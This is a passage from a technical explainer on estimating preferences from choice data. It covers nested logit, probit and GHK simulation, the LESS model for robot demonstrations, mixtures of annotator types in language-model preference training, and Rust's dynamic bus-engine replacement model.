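The formula takes hardly more computation than softmax, but fitting all the parameters together is harder because the log-likelihood may have more than one peak. McFadden describes a method that avoids this problem by fitting the parameters in stages. The learner first fits a softmax to the choices within each nest, then uses the result to compute a single value for each nest, and finally fits another softmax to the choices between nests. The estimates are somewhat less precise than those from fitting everything at once.

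Extra data of the same kind may not reveal the nesting parameter. Suppose a learner sees many travellers choose from the same three options, with shares of 41%, 29% and 29%, and knows only that the two buses are equally good. Several explanations fit perfectly:

| Nesting parameter | Car's reward minus a bus's | Share driving with both buses | Predicted share driving with one bus |
|---|---|---|---|
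| 0 | 0.35 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 41% | 50% |
| close to 1 | −0.35 | 41% | 41% |

The explanations differ even on whether people prefer the car. A few hundred choices made on days without the blue bus would distinguish them, but a million more choices made with every option available would not. Differences in fares or travel times between travellers can also help, if the learner knows how these affect the reward.

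The designer still has to decide which options belong together. An express bus, for example, might resemble other buses in comfort and a train in speed. McFadden's more general family of models lets an option belong to several nests and still has an explicit formula, but each additional nest can add a similarity parameter to estimate.

### Probit

Probit replaces the nests with jointly normal shocks, and each pair of options can have its own correlation. Suppose the three rewards are equal, the shocks have the same variance, and the car's shock is independent of the buses'. The car's share is then 33% if the buses' shocks are uncorrelated, 38.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 50% if they are identical.

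These figures come from a formula that works only in special cases. In general, the probability of choosing the car is the probability that its utility is higher than every other option's. Computing this requires integrating over the differences in utility between the car and each other option, so the integral has one fewer dimension than there are options. A grid with ten points per dimension has 100 points for three options and $10^9$ for ten. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, described such calculations as elementary for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that.

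A learner has to repeat the integral for each person in the data. The lecture notes in LSE's *Classical Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) give an example with 2,000 people who each choose among ten options. With the grid above, evaluating the likelihood once would take 2 trillion calculations, or about 23 days at a million a second. The search for the best parameters repeats that evaluation at every step.

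Probit also has more parameters to estimate. The differences between ten options have 45 variances and covariances. One of these only sets the scale, which leaves 44 to estimate if the designer imposes no structure. Nested logit may need only one similarity parameter for each nest. In *Discrete Choice Models*, Imbens (2007) prefers a random-effects model to both, using a mixture in which tastes vary from person to person.

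### Replacing the grid with simulation

Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* describes simulation as "the researcher's response to the inability of computers to perform integration." The simplest version draws shocks for all the options, records which option comes out best, and repeats. The share of draws in which the car comes out best estimates the probability of choosing it.

Connors, Hess and Daly list several problems with this method. It may never produce a rare option, and the results depend on the random numbers. The estimated share also stays constant as the parameters change slightly, then jumps when the winner of a draw changes. Between jumps the likelihood is flat, so a search can't use its slope to find better parameters. And if someone in the data chose an option that never won a draw, the model gives that choice a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm.

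The GHK method, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, avoids the jumps by imposing one condition at a time. It first rewrites the correlated differences in terms of independent normal draws, so the first difference depends on one draw, the second on two, and so on.

When the rewards are equal and the buses' shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the red bus falls short of the car is exactly 50%. GHK then draws the size of the shortfall from the part of the distribution where the red bus does fall short, and computes the probability that the blue bus falls short too. If the red bus is far behind, at the 10th percentile of that range, the blue bus probably is as well, and the probability is 97%. It is 78% at the median and 56% at the 90th percentile, where the red bus is nearly level with the car. Multiplying each by 50% and averaging gives a 38.4% probability that the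 traveller drives, close to the true 38.5%.

Each factor is an ordinary normal probability, so the result changes smoothly with the parameters and never reaches zero. With ten options, each simulated sequence takes nine such probabilities, so a hundred sequences take 900, compared with a billion for the grid. For LSE's 2,000 people, one evaluation of the likelihood needs 1.8 million normal probabilities, or about two seconds at the earlier speed.

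The remaining noise also introduces a bias. The GHK average is an unbiased estimate of the probability, but the learner uses its logarithm, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. According to the LSE notes, the number of simulated sequences per person therefore has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of people. With four times as many people, each person needs at least twice as many sequences, so the total work is at least eight times as large.

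The learner should also reuse the same random numbers throughout the search, so that the likelihood changes only when the parameters do. The manual for Stata's *ghk( )* describes two ways to get more accuracy from the same number of draws. One uses evenly spread sequences of points instead of random numbers, and the other pairs each number $u$ between 0 and 1 with $1-u$, so that their errors partly cancel.

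### Similar robot movements

Many of a robot's possible paths are nearly identical, because a small change to one path gives another. Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle through a narrow gap on the left or through open space on the right. Even if all the paths are equally good, softmax predicts that people will usually guide the arm to the right, only because more paths go that way.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model that discounts each movement by how crowded its neighbourhood is. For a finite set of movements, the LESS model (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") is

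$$P(c) \propto \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} s(c,c')}, \qquad s(c,c') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(c)-\phi(c')\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(c)$ lists the movement's features, such as its distance from the obstacle, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how close two movements must be to count as similar. In the bus example with equal rewards, the sum is 1 for the car and 2 for each of two identical buses, so the car gets one half and each bus gets one quarter. If the similarity between the buses is only 0.5, the car gets 43%, which is close to the nested logit figure but doesn't require assigning the buses to a group.

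The discount changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. With softmax, the robot learns too little from a movement shown in a crowded region, because many similar movements with high rewards add to the normaliser, and too much from one shown in a sparse region.

Comparing every pair among 1,000 sampled movements takes about 500,000 similarity calculations. But the similarities depend on the features, not the reward, so the robot can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate reward. The discount is then a fixed correction to each movement's score, and the log-likelihood stays concave if the reward is linear in its parameters. With probit, the robot has to recompute the integrals whenever the parameters change.

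Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the summed similarities, using a version of $s$ divided by the bandwidth. Their formula includes each movement's similarity to itself, a term that grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks. A working implementation has to leave this term out or set a minimum bandwidth.

### Testing LESS on people

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same paths plus two more that resembled the right one. Softmax predicted that the share choosing the left path would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one.

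This result from 37 people is good evidence against softmax but weaker evidence for LESS. The study's equivalence test could show only that the true share was within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction. Bobu and colleagues also treated the three right-hand paths as identical. If each pair of those paths instead had a similarity of about 0.65, LESS would predict 41%. Nested logit with a nesting parameter of about 0.76 would predict the same share, but the study compared LESS only with softmax.

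They then tested inference on simulated demonstrations, where they knew the true reward. The model that had generated the demonstrations, whether LESS or softmax, recovered that reward better than the other. LESS's extra realism therefore helps only if people behave more like LESS than softmax, and the evidence for that is the small online study.

In the robot-arm experiment, 12 people guided an arm carrying a coffee mug. They had to keep it close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in the third. The robot couldn't sum over all possible movements, so it estimated the normaliser from samples of 10 to 1,000. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the inferred rewards varied between them.

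When the robot learned from one person's demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements. The difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. The more realistic model could therefore save computation here by giving stable results with fewer sampled movements. The table task showed a similar pattern, but the task of avoiding the person's body did not.

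When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations together, the result reversed at the smallest sample size, and softmax was the more consistent model. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations in sparse regions, which influence softmax's inference so heavily that it reaches much the same answer whichever movements the robot samples. The experiment could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. If the demonstrations in sparse regions are unrepresentative, softmax will consistently infer the wrong rewards.

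## Mixed populations: annotators with different preferences

When Bobu and colleagues' robot learned from the pooled demonstrations of 12 people, it treated them as if they came from one person. Language-model developers usually do the same with comparisons. They pool many annotators' choices and fit a single reward. If the annotators want different things, that reward describes the group badly, and anonymous choices may not contain enough information to find a better description.

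### One reward for a divided group

Suppose half of the annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half are indifferent between all three. Every annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but A actually does so 74% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of several.

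When annotators disagree, rewards fitted to balanced data still rank responses by their total wins, as they do for a single annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They point out that this is the ranking given by the Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

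Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the reward by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average reward rises by 1.2, but the answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

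The Borda count differs from the average reward because each person contributes a response's percentile in their own ranking, which barely reflects how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, since catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the Borda count and the average reward rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. The Pell Grant violates this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most topics.

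Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the pooled fit favours a response that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups compare summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for those who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for those who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for those who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
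| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward and the highest win rate.

As with cyclic preferences, the result depends on which pairs the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. Changing the frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The ranking by average reward doesn't depend on these frequencies, and collecting more data with the same frequencies doesn't bring the Borda ranking closer to it.

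### Hidden types

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of $k$ types, each with its own reward. If type $t$ has reward $r_t$ and makes up a share $\alpha_t$ of the annotators, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \alpha_t\, \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big)$$

The learner has to estimate each type's share of the population and its rewards without knowing anyone's type. Suppose half of the annotators pick A over B 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The pooled picks split evenly, since $\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. They would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent, or if a tenth of the annotators picked A 95% of the time and the rest 45%. A learner that gets one anonymous pick from each person can't tell these populations apart, however many people it asks.

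The learner can't even determine which response has the higher average reward. In the last population, A's average reward is 0.11 higher than B's. Swapping the two responses gives a population where the pooled picks are the same but B's average reward is 0.11 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice model.

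### How much a ranking reveals

A ranking contains more information than isolated picks because it links several choices by the same person. In the standard model, Plackett–Luce, the person picks a favourite from all the options with softmax probabilities, then picks a favourite from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that a mixture of $k$ such models is not identifiable with $2k-1$ or fewer options, even if everyone ranks all of them.

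For two types, the theorem rules out three options. Their proof can be used to construct two populations that produce the same rankings:

| Population | Share of people | Chance of ranking A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 19%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings has the same frequency in population 1 as in population 2. But a fifth of the people in population 1 like A least, while everyone in population 2 likes A best.

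The construction works because people who are indifferent between B and C reveal only where they place A. The frequencies of A's three positions sum to one, so they give two independent numbers, but there are three unknowns (A's reward for each of the two types and the share of one type). With $k$ types and $2k-1$ options, there are $2k-2$ independent numbers for $2k-1$ unknowns.

Zhao and colleagues prove that four options are enough to identify two types, and conjecture that $2k$ options are enough for $k$ types. They also show that full rankings of ten options identify up to 24 types for all but a negligible set of parameter values. Neither guarantee covers a 2008 study by Gormley and Murphy, which used rankings of five candidates to divide Irish voters into four blocs, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

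Later work on language models mentions three responses instead of four. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient when annotators have hidden types, which is a reason to collect three-way or richer feedback. This argument is compatible with the earlier theorem if three-way feedback is necessary but not always sufficient.

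Zhao and Xia (2019) show in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that if each type can have any reward for each option, rankings of three options at a time aren't enough to identify two types in every possible population, however many options there are in total. Rankings of four are enough. To use three-way rankings, the learner has to assume more, for example that rewards depend on known features of the responses, or accept failures in exceptional populations like those in the table.

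### Expectation–maximisation

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the types, the learner still needs an algorithm to find them. The usual one is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing each person's type and refitting each type's reward. Suppose many people from the evenly divided population each choose between A and B three times, and the learner records which answers came from the same person.

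The learner starts with a guess, say two equally large types that choose A 70% and 40% of the time. In the expectation step, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each person is to belong to each type. Three choices of A have a likelihood of $0.7^3 = 0.343$ under the first type and $0.4^3 = 0.064$ under the second, so someone who made them has an 84% probability of belonging to the first type.

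In the maximisation step, the learner refits each type, weighting each person's answers by these probabilities. It now estimates that the two types choose A 80% and 23% of the time. A second round gives 89% and 14%, and further rounds approach the true values of 90% and 10%.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the log-likelihood of a mixture is not concave, so EM can stop at a poor solution. If both types start at 60%, every person is equally likely to belong to either. Refitting then sets both types to 50%, and EM stays there, treating everyone as indifferent. Practitioners usually run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which multiplies the computation and still doesn't guarantee the best answer.

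With only one answer per person, EM's failure is harder to notice because it appears to find two types. Starting again from 70% and 40%, it stops after one round at 66% and 35%, since these values reproduce the even split. It would reach the same values if everyone were indifferent, so the two types are only an adjusted version of its starting guess.

### The method of moments

EM goes through all the data in every round. Zhao and colleagues propose a method of moments that goes through the data once. For two types and four options, it has three steps:

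1. Count how often each of 20 events occurs, such as "A comes first" or "A comes first and B second".
2. Write the probability of each event as a formula in the unknown shares and rewards.
3. Search for the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the formulas and the observed frequencies.

For example, if A comes first in 8 of 20 rankings, the types' average chance of ranking A first, weighted by their shares, should be close to 40%. The search uses only the 20 frequencies, so it doesn't get slower as the number of rankings grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided no option's chance of coming first is arbitrarily close to zero.

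The experiment compared the two methods on 2,000 simulated datasets of up to 2,000 rankings each. The method of moments was much faster, and its running time grew more slowly with the number of rankings. It was also more accurate with more than 1,000 rankings, because EM's error did not fall as the data grew. But EM ran for a fixed 10 or 20 rounds, whether or not it had converged. The experiment is good evidence that the method of moments gives better estimates when time is limited, but not that EM would be less accurate if it ran until it converged.

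### Partial rankings

People rarely rank every option. Zhao and Xia worked out which partial rankings identify two types when there are at least four options:

| What people report | Identifies two types? |
|---|---|
| Favourites from sets of two or three | No |
| Rankings of three options | No |
| First and second choices among all options | No |
| First and second choices, plus pairwise comparisons | Yes |
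| Favourites from sets of two, three and four | Yes |
| Rankings of four options | Yes |

They then simulated two types ranking ten options. Complete rankings allowed a choice of which events to count. Counting either first and second choices plus pairwise comparisons, or favourites from sets of two to four, gave smaller errors than the 2016 method, which relies on the first three places. The new versions took slightly longer to run.

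When the learner had only partial rankings, lists of people's top three gave the smallest errors. But these lists require more work from annotators. Zhao and Xia cite evidence that picking favourites from a long list takes much longer than ranking a short one. If annotators' time is fixed, a less informative kind of ranking could therefore still be the better choice.

### Types of annotator in language-model training

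Counting how often each ranking occurs doesn't work for language models, because almost every response is new. EM adapts more easily, since the refitting step can train a neural network. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions of DPO that infer hidden annotator types and train a policy for each. One of them, EM-DPO, also estimates how common each type is.

A developer who needs one policy for everyone then has to combine them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a follow-up, MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. In the Pell Grant example, always leaving out the information gives low-income students a regret of 10 units, and always including it gives the others a regret of 1 unit. Including it ten times in eleven reduces the largest regret to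 about 0.9 units.

Shirali and colleagues object that EM makes DPO considerably more complex and isn't guaranteed to succeed, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions. They aim to maximize average reward instead, because comparisons leave an additive constant in each type's reward undetermined. Adding 100 to all of one type's rewards doesn't change the ranking by average reward, but it can change which type appears worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem. MinMax-DPO instead avoids it by using regret, which compares two rewards of the same type, so the constant cancels.

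### Recording who gave each answer

A company that pays annotators can usually tell who gave which answer, so keeping that record should cost little. In the population where half the annotators choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, a person who answers the same question twice gives the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Twenty such pairs of answers would typically be more than 80 times as likely under the divided population as under the indifferent one, as long as people don't repeat remembered answers.

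Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct DPO. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of 4 in favour of a response and the other half have a gap of 1 against it. The average gap is 1.5, so DPO would predict that people pick the response 82% of the time, but they pick it 63% of the time. The correction adds a term for how much the gap varies between people. With the exact variance, it gives 52%, which is too low but roughly halves the error.

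To estimate the variance, Shirali and colleagues train a network on pairs of answers by the same person to predict how often one person would give both. The network can generalise across questions, so annotators don't have to answer the same question twice. They also prove that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical methods, can reliably estimate the variance without data on which answers came from the same person.

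Two answers per person can show that people differ, but not exactly how. The 82% agreement would also occur if 32% of people always chose A, 32% always chose B and the rest chose at random. It takes at least four answers per person to distinguish this population from the one with two types, so recording who gave each answer is much more useful if each annotator answers many questions.

A more expensive option is to have every type label every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the policy with the highest average reward by using only the pairs on which all types agree. In the example with gaps of 4 and −1, both types pick the response 26.4% of the time and both reject it 1.3% of the time. The ratio is about 20, or $e^3$, where 3 is the sum of the two gaps. Dividing this sum by the number of types gives the correct average of 1.5.

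The method discards the other 72% of the pairs. With ten types and two evenly matched responses, it would discard 99.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types and they follow Bradley–Terry, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the right policy has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The result covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the trained and reference policies.

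They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of annotator that preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO on anonymous picks agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the version that uses unanimous picks agreed on 71.7%. But for each training pair, they sampled the three types' picks repeatedly until all three agreed, so the gain of about four percentage points doesn't account for the extra labels they discarded.

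A developer can avoid the waste by not training the policy directly from the picks. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the comparisons with the average before running DPO. This uses all the data and still finds the right policy if the learner can identify each type's reward. It requires extra training and memory for each type, and the developer has to sort annotators into types, perhaps with a questionnaire.

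Knowing which annotator made each choice doesn't help when the same person answers under different instructions. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to both kinds of judgment and tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It scored the harmful response higher on 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness data.

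They also tried a model that estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Judging each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Fitting this model doesn't require a record of which instruction applied to which pair, but the model treats the rewards of the two responses as independent draws, although a single annotator's tastes or instructions can affect both. If the developer has that record, fitting a separate reward for each instruction avoids the assumption.

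## Choices with long-run consequences: Rust's bus-engine study

When an annotator picks the worse of two responses, the mistake doesn't affect the next pair. Many other choices change what the person will face later, and a learner that ignores this can badly misjudge what the person values. Rust (1987) studied one such choice in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which buses should get a new or rebuilt engine. A replacement cost thousands of dollars immediately but reduced repairs and breakdowns for years. Rust used the maintenance records to infer how Zurcher weighed the immediate expense against the later benefits.

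### Harold Zurcher's buses

The study covers 104 buses and up to ten years of monthly records, for a total of 8,156 observations. The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The actions are to keep the engine or replace it. In most months a bus stays in its interval or moves up by one, and a replacement resets its mileage to zero.

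If mileage were all that mattered, the best plan would be to replace every engine at some fixed mileage. But across the fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so he must have known things that the odometer did not show. Rust therefore added to each action's reward a shock that only Zurcher sees. For example, a failed component might lower the reward for keeping an engine, and a full workshop might lower the reward for replacing it.

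Apart from the shocks, keeping an engine has a running cost that rises with mileage, and replacing it has a fixed cost. The learner has to estimate the fixed cost and how fast the running cost rises. Choices reveal both only relative to the size of the shocks, but Rust knew what a replacement actually cost, so he could convert the estimates to dollars. For the 37 buses bought in 1975, the estimated replacement cost was 10.1 units and the actual cost was $7,513, so a unit was worth about $746. On this scale, monthly running costs rose by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles.

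The figure for the newer buses was $3.75, which explained why Zurcher replaced their engines about 57,600 miles sooner, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

### What a short-sighted model infers

The monthly cost of running a 1975 bus rises by $1.70 for every 5,000 miles on its engine, so a bus with 300,000 miles costs about $100 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Replacing the engine for $7,513 can be worthwhile only because that saving recurs every month.

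Rust also fitted a model in which Zurcher considers only the current month. This model can explain the replacements only if monthly running costs rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, which would make the same bus cost over $4,200 a month more to run. Rust considered such a rapid increase implausible.

The choices themselves are weaker evidence that Zurcher planned ahead. For the 1975 buses, the observed decisions are only about 6.5 times as likely under the forward-looking model as under the short-sighted one, and the test narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is much stronger when all 104 buses are assumed to share one set of costs (p ≈ 0.0004), but Rust's tests rejected that assumption. When he allowed running costs to be any function of mileage, the two models fitted equally well. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall 2023) corrected some discrepancies in the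 data and got essentially the same p-values. The case for the forward-looking model therefore depends heavily on what we already know about the cost of running a bus.

### The soft Bellman equation

To score a trial reward, the learner needs the probability that Zurcher would replace an engine if that were his reward. That probability depends on how much he would gain from having a newer engine next month, which depends on what he would do next month and in every month after that.

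Let $V(s)$ be the total reward he can expect from state $s$ onwards, before he sees the month's shocks. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight he gives next month relative to this one. Rust set it to 0.9999 in the forward-looking model and 0 in the short-sighted one. Apart from its shock, the value of action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Zurcher takes the action with the highest sum of $Q$ and shock. With independent extreme value shocks, scaled so that the rationality parameter is 1, the choice probabilities are again a softmax, this time of $Q$. The expected value of the best action also has an explicit formula, $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting the expression for $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

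$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp\Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

The unknown $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the learner has to find a $V$ that, when put into the right side, gives the same $V$ back. This is called a fixed point, and there is exactly one when $\gamma$ is below 1.

Suppose an engine is either new or old, and a new one has a 20% chance of becoming old each month. An old engine costs 1 unit a month to run, a new one costs nothing, and a replacement costs 3 units. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a new engine is worth 2.07 units more than an old one, and the manager has a 37% chance of replacing an old engine each month. If the manager faced the same costs but ignored the future, the chance would be only 12%.

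If the learner tries a running cost of 2 units, the difference in value becomes 2.73 and the replacement rate 72%. The difference doesn't double with the cost, because the manager also changes how soon he replaces engines. The learner therefore has to solve the equation again rather than rescale the old solution.

### The nested fixed-point algorithm

Rust's algorithm puts this planning problem inside the search for the best reward:

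1. Estimate from the odometer readings how mileage changes from month to month. This requires no planning.
2. Choose trial values for the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the value of all 90 states.
4. Compute the softmax probability of each decision that Zurcher made, and add up the logarithms to get the log-likelihood.
5. Use the slope of the log-likelihood to choose better trial values, and return to step 3 until it stops rising.

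The simplest way to do step 3 is to guess the values, put them into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Each round is only guaranteed to shrink the error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, so halving the error could take nearly 7,000 rounds when $\gamma$ is 0.9999. Rust used Newton's method, which solves a system of linear equations in each round, with one equation per state. It reached almost full precision in two rounds.

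A forward-looking model with 90 states was practical even in 1987. On an IBM PC, the planning step took about 60 seconds, and computing the likelihood and its slope for about 16,000 observations took another three minutes. Planning therefore took only a quarter of the total time.

### What the two noise assumptions save

The extreme value assumption gives explicit formulas for both the choice probabilities and the expected value of the best action. With normal shocks, the learner would have to compute the same kind of integrals as in probit for every state, in each round of planning, for each trial reward. This would be easy with Zurcher's two actions but not with ten. Simulation would help, but it would have to run inside both the planning loop and the loop over trial rewards.

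Rust's other assumption is that, given the mileage, this month's shocks are independent of last month's. Without this assumption, an engine that runs badly this month would probably run badly next month too, and Zurcher would plan for this, so the shocks would be part of the state. With ten levels for each of the two shocks, the 90 states would become 9,000, and a dense linear solve would take a million times as many operations. Since the shocks aren't recorded, the learner would also have to average over all the sequences of shocks that could have led to the recorded decisions.

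Rust tested whether the shocks were independent by adding the previous month's decision to the model, which should not help predict the current one if they were. He found no strong evidence against independence for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he did for the newer buses (p = 0.004), perhaps because they differed in ways the model left out. The independence assumption, which kept the computation small, was therefore probably wrong for part of the fleet.

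More recent methods can relax it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a method by Hu and Yang that gives each engine a hidden condition that persists from month to month. For each trial reward, the method trains a policy by simulation, then compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour over five consecutive periods. In 400 simulated datasets, its estimates of seven parameters centred on the true values. The method avoids dividing the hidden condition into levels, but it still has to find a new policy for each trial reward.

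### The curse of dimensionality

Newton's method is fast because it needs few rounds, but the cost of each round grows steeply. Solving a dense system of linear equations takes roughly the cube of the number of states. Suppose Rust had also recorded an engine's age and oil pressure, with 90 levels for each:

| Quantities in the state | States | Operations per solve | Time at a billion operations a second |
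|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage | 90 | 7 × 10^5 | under a millisecond |
| Mileage and age | 8,100 | 5 × 10^11 | about 9 minutes |
| Mileage, age and oil pressure | 729,000 | 4 × 10^17 | about 12 years |

These times are for one solve. A search that tries 50 rewards, with two rounds of Newton's method for each, needs 100 solves, which take about 15 hours with two quantities.

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid it for every problem with continuous states and actions. But particular problems can be much easier. A bus can't jump from 50,000 miles to 300,000 in a month, so most entries in the table of transition probabilities are zero. Rust estimated that using this pattern would cut his 60 seconds to less than 30.

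The time savings can be much larger in bigger problems. Rawat simulated engines with several parts that wear out independently, each with 20 levels of wear. Estimating the costs with the nested algorithm took 4.4 seconds with three parts (8,000 states) and 163.5 seconds with four (160,000 states). That is a 37-fold increase, whereas the time for a dense solve would have grown 8,000-fold. The cubic rule is therefore a poor forecast when a problem has structure the algorithm can exploit, though it remains a warning for other problems.

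### Letting the data do the planning

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the planning problem for every trial reward. The nested algorithm works out what Zurcher would do in the future under each reward, but the records already show what he does at each mileage. If he was planning well, the learner can use his actual policy to compute the value of the future. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method has four steps:

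1. Estimate the probability of replacement in each state from how often Zurcher replaced engines there.
2. Work out the average shock behind each action. With extreme value noise, this is minus the logarithm of the action's probability. An action that he takes 2% of the time must have had an average shock of 3.9 in its favour when he took it.
3. Follow his estimated policy forward from each state and action, and compute the expected discounted total of each feature and of the shocks. Each total is the solution of one linear system.
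4. Fit an ordinary softmax model to his decisions, with the feature totals in place of the features and the shock total as a fixed correction.

Rust's linear model has two features, replacements and the mileage of the engines in use, so step 3 requires solving three linear systems. After that, trying another reward requires no planning, and the log-likelihood in step 4 is concave.

But the observed frequencies are noisy. Zurcher replaced only 33 engines in the 1975 buses, so at least 57 of the 90 states have no recorded replacement. The estimated replacement probability in those states is zero or missing, and step 2 may require the logarithm of zero. The learner has to smooth the frequencies first, which adds assumptions about states where it has little data.

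Rawat's simulations show this loss of precision. With 20 states, the nested algorithm and the Hotz–Miller method had nearly the same typical error in one of the running-cost parameters (0.31 and 0.32). With 400 states, the errors were 0.27 and 0.53. Since error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the Hotz–Miller method would need roughly four times as much data to close that gap. With 8,000 states, the Hotz–Miller method failed because the data covered too few of them.

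In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a compromise that estimates the reward with the Hotz–Miller idea, computes the policy that this reward implies, and then estimates the reward again from the new policy. Rawat and Rust report that if the process converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the decisions with the nested algorithm, but needs fewer rounds of planning.

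### Newer estimators

Precomputing the feature totals works only if the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) removes this restriction with an estimator called the unnested fixed point. Let $F$ contain the transition probabilities under the estimated policy, and let $u_\theta$ list the expected immediate reward in each state, including the average shock, for trial parameters $\theta$. The values of the states are then

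$$V_\theta = (I - \gamma F)^{-1} u_\theta$$

The estimator needs only a few weighted sums of these values, $w^\top V_\theta$. Each equals $\lambda^\top u_\theta$, where $\lambda^\top = w^\top (I - \gamma F)^{-1}$ doesn't depend on the trial parameters. The learner solves for each $\lambda$ once, and needs slightly more of these vectors than there are parameters. It can then test any number of rewards with almost no extra computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the method is due to Oğuz and Bray, who report speedups of up to a thousandfold and allow the reward to be a neural network.

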